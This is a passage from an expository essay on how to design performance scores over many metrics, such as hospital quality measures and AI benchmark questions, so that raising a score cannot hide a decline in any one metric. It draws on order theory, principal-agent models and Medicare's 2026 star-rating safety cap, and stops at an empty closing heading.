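*Partially Ordered Sets* (Dushnik and Miller, 1941) introduced the dimension of an order, which is the smallest number of complete rankings that together reproduce the order. The rankings reproduce it if one item is at least as high as another in the order exactly when every ranking places it at least as high. A monotone score that meets the improvement objective reproduces the order in this way with k lists of numbers, so k can't be smaller than the dimension.

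Choose a low and a high value for each of the d metrics, such as 60 and 61. For each metric i, let aᵢ be the profile that is high only on metric i, and let bᵢ be the profile that is high on every metric except i. Since bᵢ is lower than aᵢ on metric i, the improvement objective requires some published score to be lower at bᵢ than at aᵢ. Suppose a single score, s, did this for both metric 1 and metric 2. Then

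s(a₁) > s(b₁) ≥ s(a₂) > s(b₂) ≥ s(a₁),

which is impossible. The two ≥ signs follow from monotonicity, because b₁ is at least as high as a₂ on every metric, and b₂ is at least as high as a₁. Each metric therefore needs its own score, and the agency needs d in total.

For 52 metrics, the proof uses only 104 profiles, and the high and low values can be as close together as we like. The proof therefore covers any attainable set in which a hospital can move a short distance in every direction from some profile.

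By the same argument, the example of calls by patient and by day needs at least four scores even if we allow any monotone formula, not just weighted sums. In every profile below, surgical and medical calls add up to the same total as weekday and weekend calls. Each profile lists surgical, weekday, medical and weekend calls, in that order.

| Metric i | aᵢ | bᵢ |
|---|---|---|
| Surgical | (12, 10, 8, 10) | (11, 12, 13, 12) |
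| Weekday | (10, 12, 10, 8) | (12, 11, 12, 13) |
| Medical | (8, 10, 12, 10) | (13, 12, 11, 12) |
| Weekend | (10, 8, 10, 12) | (12, 13, 12, 11) |

In each row, bᵢ is lower than aᵢ on metric i, but it is at least as high as the a-profiles in the other three rows. So the agency needs four scores, whatever monotone formula it uses.

Similar profiles exist for every pointed cone if the attainable set has an interior within its own dimension. For each metric on an edge of the cone, there is a direction that lowers that metric slightly and raises all the other edge metrics by much more. Starting from an interior profile, a small step in that direction gives bᵢ, and an equal step in the opposite direction gives aᵢ. In this case, ConeGeneratingRank is therefore the minimum for all monotone scores, not only for weighted sums.

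Order dimension gives a lower limit on the number of scores needed, but that many scores are not always enough. Hack, Braun and Gottwald (2022) note in *On a geometrical notion of dimension for partially ordered sets* that the two numbers are equal for countable sets but can differ for larger ones. Their example ranks pairs of real numbers by the first number and uses the second to break ties. This ranking is complete, so its dimension is 1, but no countable family of numerical scores reproduces it.

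### Metrics with few possible values

Kabra and colleagues leave discrete metrics for future work, but a result in order theory covers part of this case. If each of d metrics records only pass or fail, a profile is the set of metrics that the hospital passes, and one profile dominates another if it contains every pass in the other and at least one more. Hodor and Sordyl (2025), in *Local dimension of a Boolean lattice*, state that the dimension of this order is d. So if every combination of passes and fails is attainable, making the metrics coarser does not reduce the number of scores needed.

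Hodor and Sordyl do find that each profile can appear in fewer rankings if rankings may leave some profiles out. With four pass-or-fail metrics, there are 16 profiles. A computer search found four partial rankings that reproduce dominance, with each profile appearing in at most three. For d pass-or-fail metrics, no profile has to appear in more than 5d/7 rankings, rounded up. This reduction disappears when metrics can take any whole number as a value. Even for pass-or-fail metrics, partial rankings would be awkward to publish, since patients would have to check which rankings contain both of the profiles they want to compare.

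Fewer scores than metrics can be enough when only a few profiles are attainable. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Dimension of a partially ordered set* gives a theorem by Hiraguchi that the dimension is at most the size of the largest set of mutually incomparable items. If a hospital can choose among 20 treatment protocols, and at most three of the resulting profiles are mutually incomparable, then three monotone scores are enough, even with 52 metrics. However, the scores might be little more than three ranked lists of the protocols. Finding the best design can also be slow, because checking whether a given number of scores is enough is NP-complete for three or more, though it takes polynomial time for two.

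### Metrics that almost move together

Weighted sums reduce the number of scores needed only when the metrics have an exact linear relation, such as the rising line for survival from pneumonia and COVID-19. If the two rates instead have a correlation of 0.99 and a hospital can move even slightly off the line in any direction, the attainable set is two-dimensional and the agency needs two scores.

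A correlation across hospitals may also reveal little about what any one hospital can do. Survival for both diseases may be high at well-funded hospitals and low at poorly funded ones, which produces a strong correlation. But each hospital could move nurses from its COVID-19 ward to its pneumonia ward. A score that counts only pneumonia survival would give managers a reason to do this. They may have had no reason before the agency published the score, so past data would not show such moves.

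The agency can get an approximate guarantee if it knows a limit on how far the metrics can separate. Suppose f₁ and f₂ never differ by more than e in any attainable profile, and the agency publishes only f₁. If f₁ does not fall, then

f₂' ≥ f₁' − e ≥ f₁ − e ≥ f₂ − 2e,

so f₂ can fall by at most 2e. No smaller limit would be safe, because f₂ might start e above f₁ and end e below it. The limit applies to the whole period, not to each step, so a hospital cannot get around it with many small moves.

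For example, if the two survival rates never differ by more than 1.5 points, a hospital's COVID-19 survival rate could fall by up to 3 points while its pneumonia survival rate stays the same. An agency might well find three more deaths per hundred patients unacceptable. But by the same inequalities, f₂ can't fall if f₁ rises by 2e or more, so an agency could restore the full guarantee for large gains by crediting only rises of at least 3 points.

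The bound of 2e also applies to a metric that stays within e of a weighted sum of the published scores, if no weight is negative. A correlation alone is not enough to determine e, because it describes typical differences and the bound depends on the largest one. If both metrics have the same mean and a standard deviation of 10 points, a correlation of 0.99 means their difference has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. Among 3,000 hospitals with normally distributed differences, the largest would be around 5 points, which makes 2e about 10. With other distributions, 2e could be much larger.

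Vázquez, Fernández Torres and colleagues (2017), in *MILP Method for Objective Reduction in Multi-objective Optimization*, calculate approximate guarantees for finite lists of Pareto-optimal profiles. They rescale each metric so that its values on the list run from 0 to 1. Their error, δ, is the most that an omitted metric can worsen when no published metric does. One version of the method finds the fewest metrics that keep δ below a chosen limit, and another finds the smallest δ for a chosen number of metrics. Finding the fewest metrics is NP-hard even when δ must be zero, since it amounts to choosing the smallest set of published metrics such that, in every pair of profiles, each profile is better than the other on at least one of them.

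Leaving out even one metric can cause a large error. In an example from Vázquez and colleagues with four metrics and five profiles, leaving out the best candidate gives a δ of 0.667, or two thirds of that metric's range, and leaving out any other gives a δ of 1. They also tested the method on 7,776 building designs with 12 metrics, using two random samples of 200 designs. Both samples led to the same choice of metrics, but the errors differed considerably in size. An agency could therefore rely on a sample to choose which metrics to publish and still badly underestimate the possible loss.

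The rescaling can also hide differences in importance. A δ of 0.1 means 1.5 points of survival if survival ranges from 80 to 95, and 7 points of restraint if restraint ranges from 20 to 90. An agency would probably want a separate limit for each metric.

### Noisy data

Random error affects both the published scores and the relations an agency uses to design them. Suppose a hospital treats 100 pneumonia patients a year, each with a 90 percent chance of survival. Even if its care never changes, its measured survival will drop by at least 4 points about one year in five.

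Publishing more scores makes this worse. If nothing changes at a hospital and the errors are independent, the chance that no score falls is about one in four with two scores and about one in a thousand with ten. Even if the hospital truly improves all ten metrics, each by one standard deviation of the error in the measured change, it has only an 18 percent chance of showing no drop. A guarantee that applies only when no score falls would then rarely apply, even though the scores are monotone. The agency could ignore small drops, but this weakens the guarantee. If each measurement is within η of the truth and the agency ignores drops of up to t, the true metric may have fallen by as much as t + 2η.

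Independent errors can also hide an exact relation between metrics, but then the agency only uses more scores than it needs. Too little data is more dangerous because it can suggest false relations, and scores that rely on one can leave a metric unprotected. For example, the profiles of 30 hospitals can differ in at most 29 independent directions, so they will always suggest exact relations among 52 metrics, including some that do not exist.

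*Low-Rank Multi-Objective Linear Programming* (Löhne and Zillmann, 2025) suggests dropping directions of variation smaller than the uncertainty in the data. This is closely related to principal component analysis, a standard statistical method that keeps the directions with the most variation. An agency could simplify its metrics this way, but it would still have to work out how much each unpublished metric could fall in the dropped directions.

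It would also have to avoid treating a metric as protected just because other metrics predict it. In an example from Löhne and Zillmann, any two of three metrics predict the third perfectly but do not protect it, as with the fixed total of calls. Vázquez and colleagues similarly criticize methods that choose metrics by correlation, because these methods cannot guarantee that the chosen metrics preserve dominance.

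### Curved relations

Kabra and colleagues also leave non-linear relations for future work. Their count can be too high for such metrics, because it depends on the flat space that contains the attainable profiles. Suppose f₁ is the percentage of patients who get an early X-ray, f₂ is the percentage of those patients who then get the right drug, and f₃ is the percentage of all patients who get both. Then

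f₃ = f₁ × f₂ / 100.

The profiles lie on a curved surface that doesn't fit in any plane, so r is 3 and the procedure requires three scores. But publishing only f₁ and f₂ is enough, because f₃ cannot fall unless one of them does. In general, a set of scores meets the improvement objective exactly when every metric is a non-decreasing function of the scores. These functions don't have to be linear, but the agency has to know that they are non-decreasing throughout the attainable set.

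Data from current hospitals may not show that raising a score can eventually harm another metric. Suppose that as hospitals cut careless prescribing, restraint and survival both rise, because fewer patients suffer side effects. Once restraint passes 60, doctors begin to withhold drugs from patients who need them, and survival falls. If every hospital is still below 60, the data will show the two metrics rising together, and restraint will look like a safe score to publish alone. Hospitals that try to raise their restraint score will eventually pass 60, and survival will then fall as the score keeps rising.

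## Can one number work if the designer knows how the rated party will respond?

The improvement objective protects every metric against every move a hospital could make, even moves no manager would choose. An agency that can predict the managers' choice has an easier task, because its score only has to lead them to a move that harms no metric.

The average of survival and restraint fails the improvement objective because a hospital can raise it by holding back antibiotics. But suppose the hospital's cheapest way to gain a point is to buy a rapid test that distinguishes bacterial from viral infections, which would raise both metrics. The managers would then buy the test, and the average would do no harm at this hospital.

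Economists call this a principal-agent problem. The agency is the principal, which sets a reward, and the hospital is the agent, which decides how to respond and bears the cost. Kabra and colleagues say their work extends earlier research on such problems, in which researchers designed scalar scores. They add the improvement objective, which a scalar score usually cannot meet.

### Predicting the response

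Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, give a simple model of the response, which they built for AI benchmarks but which also fits hospitals. The list a gives the effort a hospital puts into each activity. A table G gives the change in each metric per unit of each activity, so the metrics change by Ga. The effort costs ½aᵀCa, where C is a table of cost coefficients, so each extra unit of an activity costs more than the last, and work on one activity can make another more expensive.

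If the score has weights v and a point of score is worth one unit of cost, the hospital maximises

vᵀGa − ½aᵀCa.

At the best choice, a little more of any activity would add as much to the cost as to the score. This gives Gᵀv = Ca, so the hospital chooses a = C⁻¹Gᵀv, and its metrics change by

Ga = Mv, where M = GC⁻¹Gᵀ.

An agency that knows M can predict what any set of weights will do. Suppose that for hospital X, with survival first and restraint second,

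M = [[1, −0.6], [−0.6, 1]].

Each unit of weight on survival raises survival by 1 point and lowers restraint by 0.6, because staff time moves from one to the other. Each unit of weight on restraint raises restraint by 1 point and lowers survival by 0.6. With weights (1, 1), both metrics rise by 0.4. With weights (2, 1), survival rises by 1.4 but restraint falls by 0.2. Both metrics rise as long as the weight on survival is between 0.6 and 1.67 times the weight on restraint.

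However many metrics there are, some score with non-negative weights raises all of them, unless the metrics have a weighted total, also with non-negative weights, that the hospital cannot change. Suppose no such score exists. A theorem closely related to Gordan's then gives non-negative weights u, not all zero, for which no entry of Mu is positive, so uᵀMu cannot be positive. But uᵀMu is twice the cost of the effort that a score with weights u would induce, so it cannot be negative either. The cost must be zero, so the score induces no effort. That happens only if nothing the hospital does can change the total with weights u.

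This is again the condition for a pointed cone. If a hospital's 52 metrics vary independently, the agency needs 52 monotone scores to protect them against every possible move. But if the agency knows the hospital's M, a single weighted sum is enough to make the hospital improve all of them.

### Work that the agency cannot measure

The standard model of incentives for several tasks comes from Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). They wanted to explain why so many employment contracts pay a fixed wage, even where employers can measure output well and workers respond strongly to bonuses. One of their examples is the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would focus on the basic skills covered by the tests and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication.

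In the model, a worker divides effort among tasks at a private cost. The employer measures the results with random error and pays a fixed sum plus a weighted sum of the measures. The errors make pay uncertain, which lowers its value to a risk-averse worker by ½r times the variance of pay. In these models, r stands for risk aversion, not the dimension of variation.

If the tasks do not affect each other's costs, the best weight on task i is

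vᵢ = Bᵢ / (1 + r cᵢᵢ σᵢ²),

where Bᵢ is the value to the employer of a little more effort on the task, cᵢᵢ is how fast the marginal cost of that effort rises, and σᵢ² is the variance of the measurement error. The employer should put less weight on a task that is hard to measure, but this doesn't affect the weights on the other tasks.

That changes when tasks compete for the same time. Suppose the employer can measure task 1 but not task 2, and let c₁₂ be the amount by which a unit of effort on one task raises the marginal cost of the other. The best weight on task 1 is then

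v₁ = (B₁ − B₂c₁₂/c₂₂) / (1 + rσ₁²(c₁₁ − c₁₂²/c₂₂)).

The term B₂c₁₂/c₂₂ is the value of the unmeasured work that the worker gives up to do more of the measured work. At hospital X, c₁₂/c₂₂ is 0.6. If the agency measures survival perfectly but cannot measure restraint, and values a point of each equally, the best weight on survival is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. Survival then rises by 0.4 and restraint falls by 0.24. If a point of restraint is worth twice as much as a point of survival, the best weight is −0.2, so the agency would have to penalise better survival. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that a negative weight is useless if the worker can freely lower the measured result, and the best weight is then zero.

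When tasks complement each other, c₁₂ is negative and the employer should reward the measured task more strongly. For example, a teacher might find it easier to encourage curiosity while teaching basic skills.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also describe a case in which any bonus is harmful, even if the worker does not mind risk. A homeowner hires a contractor and can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not whether the contractor is careful. The contractor will do a certain amount of work without a bonus and doesn't mind how it is divided between speed and care, so for a fixed fee the homeowner can ask for a sensible mixture. Even a small bonus for finishing on time would make the contractor put all effort into speed, and work done without any care is worth nothing to the homeowner.

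This result depends on people doing some work without a bonus. That seems reasonable for hospitals, since doctors presumably want their patients to survive whether or not an agency publishes a rating. By the same reasoning, an agency could publish a score without attaching money to it, though a hospital may still care about its reputation.

Another remedy in the paper is to separate the tasks. If an employer can divide many small tasks between two workers who will put in different amounts of effort, the best division in the model gives one worker all the easily measured tasks and the other worker the rest. The employer can then reward the measured work strongly without drawing effort away from the rest. A hospital could perhaps do this for paperwork and patient care, but it would be much harder to separate a doctor's decision to withhold antibiotics from its effect on the patient's survival.

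### Evidence from hospitals that received bonuses

Studies of hospital bonuses have found that tasks can either compete with or complement each other. Britteon, Kristensen and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Spillover Mechanisms of Payment Incentives*, examined Advancing Quality, a scheme that began in 2008 in 24 hospital trusts in the North West of England. It initially paid bonuses for the care of patients who had heart attacks, heart failure, pneumonia or one of three kinds of planned surgery. The researchers compared changes in mortality there and in other regions among emergency patients with any of 50 other conditions.

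Among patients whose physicians had no exposure to the bonuses, mortality rose by 0.32 percentage points relative to the other regions (standard error 0.11). But mortality was 0.008 points lower for each additional bonus-eligible patient a physician treated per quarter. Britteon and colleagues conclude that hospitals diverted resources from patients outside the scheme, while physicians applied what they learned from the incentives to their other patients. Over all patients outside the scheme, the increase in mortality was small and not statistically significant, so an evaluation of only the average would have missed both effects.

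*Examining the Long-term Spillover Effects of a Pay-for-Performance Program* supports the idea that improving one task can also improve similar ones. An unrewarded outcome improved when its treatment resembled that of the rewarded outcomes, but the study found no spillover when the treatments differed. In the model, shared treatments correspond to positive off-diagonal entries of M, and diverted resources to negative ones. An agency therefore has to estimate how each pair of metrics interacts, as well as how easily a hospital can improve each metric by itself.

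### Weighting the questions in an AI benchmark

Haupt and colleagues use the same kind of model to ask how much each question in an AI benchmark should count. A benchmark is a set of test questions, and its published score is usually a plain average over them. A lab can raise this score through pretraining on large amounts of text, supervised fine-tuning on example answers, or reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers.

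Let w be the value to society of better performance on each question, and let Σ be the table of variances and covariances of the random error in performance. A lab may avoid costly work if it fears that a training run will turn out badly, so the model includes the lab's risk aversion, r. Noise doesn't change the lab's response, which is still Mv, because its size does not depend on effort. But it adds a cost of ½r vᵀΣv. The effort itself costs ½vᵀMv, so the designer maximises

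wᵀMv − ½vᵀMv − ½r vᵀΣv.

Setting the derivative with respect to v to zero gives Mw − Mv − rΣv = 0, and the best weights are

v* = (M + rΣ)⁻¹Mw.

For a benchmark with one question, which has improvability x and error variance s, this becomes v* = w × x/(x + rs). If rs equals x, the question gets half the weight its value to society would suggest.

When there are several questions, noise in one affects the weights on the others, as Hospital X also shows. With w = (1, 1) and no noise, the best weights are also (1, 1). If survival remains free of noise but rΣ has an entry of 1 for restraint, the best weights fall to about (0.63, 0.39). The agency has to put less weight on survival even though it measures survival as well as before. As the noise in restraint grows without limit, the weights approach (0.4, 0), which agrees with Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula.

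To use the formula, the designer must know M, Σ and w. Haupt and colleagues estimated simpler quantities for questions in OLMES, a standard collection of language-model tests, but did not estimate all three for a real benchmark.

| Property | Data | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Value to society | Survey of 1,500 workers about the use of AI in their tasks | How much workers want AI to help with, or take over, the work a question relates to |
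| Improvability | Versions of a model with 4 billion parameters, trained in different amounts | Dollar cost of raising the chance of a correct answer |
| Noise | Eight training runs of a model with 410 million parameters, differing only in random seed | Variance in the chance of a correct answer |

A language model matched the questions to types of work. Only 6 percent of the matches, by weight, were to activities where workers wanted both automation and assistance from AI. Haupt and colleagues compared the value scores of 317 questions, and each of the 52 mathematics questions was dominated by a general-knowledge question. This result depends heavily on the choice of w. Someone who cared about scientific research would probably value mathematics more than the survey of workers suggests. The researchers acknowledge that their measure omits consumers, scientific users and safety.

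Supervised fine-tuning was the cheapest way to improve performance on 50.3 percent of the questions, at a median cost of about $8,500. Reinforcement learning was cheapest for 35.4 percent, at about $104,000, and pretraining for 14.3 percent, at about $250,000. A plain average would therefore encourage labs to work on the questions where fine-tuning is effective. However, the fine-tuning examples behind these estimates were all mathematics problems. Cheap gains on a question about public relations may come from the model getting better at multiple-choice questions in general, so the estimate may be a poor guide to the cost of teaching a model the subject.

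Noise also varied between benchmarks. After an adjustment for difficulty, HellaSwag, which asks a model to choose the most plausible continuation of a passage, had about three times as much noise as MMLU, a collection of exam questions. Other things being equal, the formula would give noisier questions less weight.

The audit is less informative about whether a score would make some abilities worse. It estimated the cost of improving performance on each question separately, so it doesn't provide the off-diagonal entries of M. It also excluded the 16.4 percent of questions that were very easy, very hard, or on which performance fell as training increased. A designer who wanted every metric to improve would most need to examine the questions with falling performance. The models were also far smaller than frontier models, and Haupt and colleagues could not tell which way this biased the results.

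The formula still largely applies in more complicated settings. If costs are not quadratic, M depends on the weights, so the designer has to look for weights that satisfy the equation when M is calculated from those same weights. If two identical labs compete for a prize, a number determined by the contest replaces r, and the weights keep the same form.

### Which kinds of effort can a score reward?

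A party can sometimes raise its metrics without doing what the metrics are meant to encourage. Publishing every metric doesn't prevent this. A teacher who reports test and homework grades separately meets the improvement objective, but a student can still raise both grades by cheating.

*How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2019) works out when a score can make honest effort the best choice. Suppose a student divides a fixed amount of effort among studying, cheating on the test and copying homework. A unit of studying adds 2 points to each grade, a unit of cheating adds 3 points to the test grade, and a unit of copying adds 3 points to the homework grade. If only the test counts, the student cheats, because cheating adds more points to the test grade than studying does. If both grades count equally, a unit of studying adds 4 points in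 total and a unit of cheating or copying adds 3, so the student studies.

This works only if cheating is not too efficient. To match one unit of studying, the student needs 2/3 of a unit of cheating and 2/3 of a unit of copying, which is more total effort than studying. But if studying added only 1 point to each grade, the student could match it with 1/3 of a unit of each and have 1/3 of a unit left to raise the grades further. Then no score that rewards higher grades could make studying the best choice.

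The general test uses a linear program to find the smallest total effort, over all actions, that would raise every metric by at least as much as one unit of the wanted action. Kleinberg and Raghavan call this minimum κ. It can't exceed 1, because one unit of the wanted action already meets the requirement. If κ is less than 1, some mix of actions meets it with less effort, and no monotone score can induce the wanted action. If κ is exactly 1, some weighted sum of the metrics with non-negative weights makes the wanted action a best response, though other responses may be equally good.

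The same holds when the designer wants a mixture of actions. If no combination of the wanted actions has a substitute that takes less effort, a weighted sum can induce any division of effort among them. Whether this is possible depends only on which actions the designer wants and how actions convert into metrics. The weights also depend on how much of each action the designer wants, how much effort the rated party has, and how quickly returns diminish.

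For a single known party, a weighted sum can induce any effort that a monotone score can, so an agency gains nothing from a more elaborate formula. Kleinberg and Raghavan's algorithm finds suitable weights in polynomial time. But they assume that the designer knows how each kind of effort affects the metrics, including the kinds the party would prefer to hide.

### One score for different parties

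The result no longer holds when one formula has to work for parties that respond differently. *Multiagent Evaluation Mechanisms* (Alon, Dobson and colleagues, 2020) describes a class with two kinds of student. Copiers can cheat only on homework, where a unit of cheating adds 9 points. If they study instead, they gain 4 points on the test and p points on homework. Crammers can cheat only on the test, where a unit of cheating also adds 9 points. If they study instead, they gain p points on the test and 4 on homework.

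The teacher could make copiers study by counting only the test, and crammers by counting only homework. A single grading rule for both groups has to balance the test and homework. Alon and colleagues solve the cases where p is 6, 4 and 1, and the same reasoning covers the values in between.

| Value of p | Rule that makes both kinds of student study |
|---|---|
| 5 to 8 | The sum of the two grades |
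| 4 or more, but below 5 | The lower of the two grades, but no weighted sum |
| 1 or more, but below 4 | None that rewards higher grades |

When p is 4, a student who studies gets 4 on both grades. Any cheating raises one grade but lowers the other, so it lowers the minimum of the two. Weighted sums fail because deterring copying requires the test to have at least 5/4 the weight of homework, while deterring cramming requires homework to have at least 5/4 the weight of the test.

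When p is 1, a copier who studies gets (4, 1), with the test score listed first, but can get (2, 5) by spending half the effort on cheating. To make the copier study, the rule must grade (4, 1) at least as high as (2, 5). It must also grade (2, 5) higher than (1, 4), because (2, 5) is better on both scores, so (4, 1) must rank above (1, 4). But a crammer who studies gets (1, 4), and the same argument with the scores swapped requires (1, 4) to rank above (4, 1), so no rule can make both students study.

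Alon and colleagues turn this argument into a general test. One type can imitate another if, with some unwanted effort, it can do at least as well on every metric as the other does with the effort the designer wants. The designer must then reward the first type's wanted effort at least as highly as the second's, or the first type will switch to the unwanted effort. A suitable monotone score exists exactly when the designer can choose a wanted effort for each type so that no loop of types, each able to imitate the next, contains one that can do strictly better on every metric than the type it imitates. In another of their examples, which works for any number of types, a weighted sum can motivate only one type, but a more elaborate score can motivate them all.

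If no score motivates every type, the designer might try to motivate as many types as possible. This problem is NP-complete for monotone scores, even with two metrics, but can be solved in polynomial time for weighted sums if the number of metrics is fixed.

Hospitals can differ in the same way. Suppose that at hospital Y every activity has twice as much effect on survival as it does at hospital X, perhaps because Y's patients are sicker. Its response table is

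M = [[4, −1.2], [−1.2, 1]].

At hospital Z, every activity instead has twice as much effect on restraint, so the two diagonal entries swap. The table below shows the changes in survival and restraint under four sets of weights.

| Weights (survival, restraint) | Hospital X | Hospital Y | Hospital Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | +0.4, +0.4 | +2.8, −0.2 | −0.2, +2.8 |
| (2, 1) | +1.4, −0.2 | +6.8, −1.4 | +0.8, +1.6 |
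| (0.86, 2.03) | −0.4, +1.5 | +1.0, +1.0 | −1.6, +7.1 |
| (0.7, 1) | +0.1, +0.6 | +1.6, +0.2 | −0.5, +3.2 |

Equal weights improve both metrics at X but lower restraint at Y. The weights that raise both metrics by 1 point at Y lower survival at X. An agency that knew how X and Y respond could compromise with a weight of 0.7 on survival and 1 on restraint. No weighted sum works for both Y and Z, because the weight on survival has to be less than 0.83 times the weight on restraint at Y and more than 1.2 times at Z.

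Even when the agency rates only hospital Y, it may not want the weights that protect both metrics. If a point of survival and a point of restraint are equally valuable and there is no noise, Haupt and colleagues' formula gives weights of (1, 1). Restraint then falls, but the sum of the two metrics rises by 2.6 points at a cost of 1.3, for a net gain of 1.3. Raising both metrics by 1 point has a cost of about 1.45, for a net gain of 0.55. An agency that maximises total benefit would therefore accept the loss of restraint, even though this violates the improvement objective.

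An agency also has to learn M before using it, and past data may not be enough. The response also depends on what hospitals believe about the score. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (Naggita, 2026), a doctoral thesis on AI decision systems, includes making such beliefs accurate as one goal of design.

The agency can avoid relying on M by scoring changes. Suppose it publishes the smaller of a hospital's two gains since the previous year. A move that lowers either metric then gives a negative score, so a hospital has no reason to pay for one when it can change nothing and score zero at no cost. If a point of score is worth one unit of cost, X raises both metrics by 0.2 points, and Y and Z each raise both by about 0.35. The rule works for any number of metrics. It doesn't contradict the impossibility result for scalar scores because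 it uses last year's profile as well as this year's.

Such a score would be little use to a patient choosing a hospital, since a poor hospital that improved slightly would rank above an excellent one that stayed the same. It would also give no credit for a large gain in survival if restraint did not improve. Managers could let both metrics worsen in one year to make gains easier in the next. Noise would also give nearly every hospital with 52 metrics a negative score.

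## What does the Medicare hospital star rating show?

To assign hospital star ratings, Medicare calculates a weighted average of each hospital's quality measures and sorts the averages into five bands. The rating is a useful case because the safety cap Medicare added in 2026 addresses the main weakness of a single score while keeping the single score.

### From 52 measures to five stars

According to the Hospital IQR Program, Medicare starts with measures that at least 100 hospitals report and puts them on a common scale, where zero is the average hospital, one unit is one standard deviation, and higher is always better. A hospital's result therefore shows how it compares with other hospitals, not how good its care is in absolute terms.

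Medicare then sorts the 52 measures into five groups and averages each hospital's results within each group. The safety group, for example, has eight measures, six of them for infections that patients catch in hospital. The summary score is a weighted average of the group scores. Mortality, safety, readmission and patient experience each count for 22 percent, and timely and effective care counts for 12 percent.

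Many hospitals treat too few patients of some kinds to have a reliable result on every measure. If a hospital has no safety measures, Medicare scales up the other weights in proportion, so mortality, readmission and patient experience count for 28.2 percent each, and timely and effective care for 15.4 percent. A single measure also counts for more when a hospital has few others in the same group. One infection rate makes up an eighth of the safety score at a hospital with all eight safety measures, but a third at a hospital with only three. Two hospitals can therefore have quite different incentives to reduce the same infection.

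To get a star rating, a hospital needs at least three measures in each of at least three groups, one of which must be mortality or safety. Medicare then compares it only with its peer group, the hospitals that have at least three measures in the same number of groups. In 2026, 2,277 hospitals had enough measures in all five groups, 749 in four and 177 in three.

Medicare uses k-means clustering to divide the summary scores in each peer group into five clusters, minimizing the sum of the squared distances between the scores and their cluster's average. Hospitals in the top cluster get five stars and those in the bottom cluster get one. Medicare doesn't decide in advance how many hospitals should get each rating. In 2026, 204 hospitals got one star, 670 got two, 991 got three, 953 got four and 385 got five.

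Two hospitals with the same summary score can get different ratings because each peer group has its own rating cutoffs. Medicare does not publish the peer groups, so patients can't see why the ratings differ. The patients and families Medicare consulted thought publishing the groups would cause confusion.

### How other strengths make up for poor safety

The table follows one hospital over two years. The group scores are invented, but the weights are Medicare's.

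| Group | Weight | Before | After | Effect on summary score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mortality | 22% | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Safety | 22% | 0.2 | −1.0 | −0.264 |
| Readmission | 22% | 0.2 | 0.8 | +0.132 |
| Patient experience | 22% | 0.2 | 1.2 | +0.220 |
| Timely and effective care | 12% | 0.2 | 0.7 | +0.060 |

The hospital's summary score rises from 0.2 to about 0.35, so its star rating may well go up. But its safety has fallen from slightly above average to worse than about five in six hospitals, assuming safety scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one.

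Under these weights, a hospital can offset a one-unit loss in safety by improving by one unit on mortality, readmission or patient experience, or by 1.83 units on timely and effective care. These trade-offs stay the same however bad the hospital's safety already is.

Strengths can also hide weaknesses within a group. A hospital that scores −2, 1 and 1 on three safety measures averages zero, the same as a hospital that is average on all three.

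If other hospitals' results stayed the same, a hospital that maximized its summary score would reach a Pareto-optimal profile, because all the weights are positive. Maximizing the star rating doesn't guarantee this. A hospital that can score above the top cluster's cutoff gets five stars for any score in that cluster, including the scores of dominated profiles, so the stars fail the optimality objective for that hospital. Managers can see the summary score in a private report and may keep trying to raise it, but patients see only the stars.

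### The safety cap

Medicare adopted its change in two stages, described in CMS's *Calendar Year 2026 Hospital Outpatient Prospective Payment System (OPPS)* (2025). In 2026 only, hospitals in the lowest quarter on safety can receive at most four stars. From 2027, these hospitals instead lose one star, unless they have only one. A hospital in this group that would have had five stars gets four under either rule. Both rules apply only to hospitals with at least three safety measures.

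The second rule affects many more hospitals than the first. The table combines the agency's estimates, as Mondaq reports them, with the 2026 result from the Hospital IQR Program.

| Rule | Hospitals with a lower rating | Rated hospitals | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-star cap, estimate from 2024 data | 14 | 2,847 | 0.5% |
| One-star reduction, estimate from 2024 data | 459 | 2,847 | 16.1% |
| Four-star cap, result in 2026 | 15 | 3,203 | 0.5% |

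The cap affected so few hospitals partly because the summary score already includes safety. A hospital in the lowest quarter for safety needs exceptional results elsewhere to earn five stars. Without the cap, 400 hospitals would have had five stars in 2026, and the cap applied to 15 of them, or about 4 percent. If safety had no bearing on the stars, the share would have been closer to 25 percent. The case that worried Medicare was therefore rare, but trade-offs that leave safety weak yet above the lowest quarter may be much more common.

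The requirement of three safety measures also exempts many hospitals. Only 2,359 of the 3,203 rated hospitals met it in 2026, so the cap could not affect the other 844, about a quarter. Medicare's reason is sensible, since one or two measures are weak evidence for taking away a star, but the requirement means that the cap does not apply to the hospitals whose safety is least well known.

The cap limits how far other strengths can make up for poor safety, but only for hospitals in the lowest quarter of safety scores. Suppose a hospital's safety score drops from 1.2 to −0.5 while gains elsewhere lift the hospital from four stars to five. If safety scores follow a bell curve, −0.5 is just above the lowest quarter, so the cap does not apply and the rating rises even though safety has become much worse.

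The one-star reduction leaves similar gaps. A hospital already in the lowest quarter for safety could become less safe while improving enough on other measures to move from the second cluster to the fourth. It would lose one star both before and after, so its published rating would rise from one star to three. Further adjustments of this kind could not make the rating meet the improvement objective, because the rating would still be a single number and hospitals could still offset a decline in one measure with gains in another.

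The rules change the incentive near the boundary. A hospital just above the lowest quarter now has a strong reason not to slip, since a tiny decline in safety could lower its rating by a whole star. A hospital far below the boundary has little more reason to improve than before, unless it can improve enough to cross it. A hospital that would have one star anyway has no additional reason to improve.

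Medicare may still revise the second stage. CMS's *Calendar Year 2027 Hospital Outpatient Prospective Payment System (OPPS)* (2026), a summary of rules proposed in July 2026, mentions another proposal to emphasise safety in the rating but gives no details.

The agency's website does not mark the hospitals that the cap affected. A hospital can work out from its private report whether it was affected, and anyone with the skills can calculate the safety quartiles from the published code and data. But a patient who relies on the website can't tell whether a four-star hospital is fairly good at everything or excellent at everything except keeping patients safe.

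### Losing a star while improving

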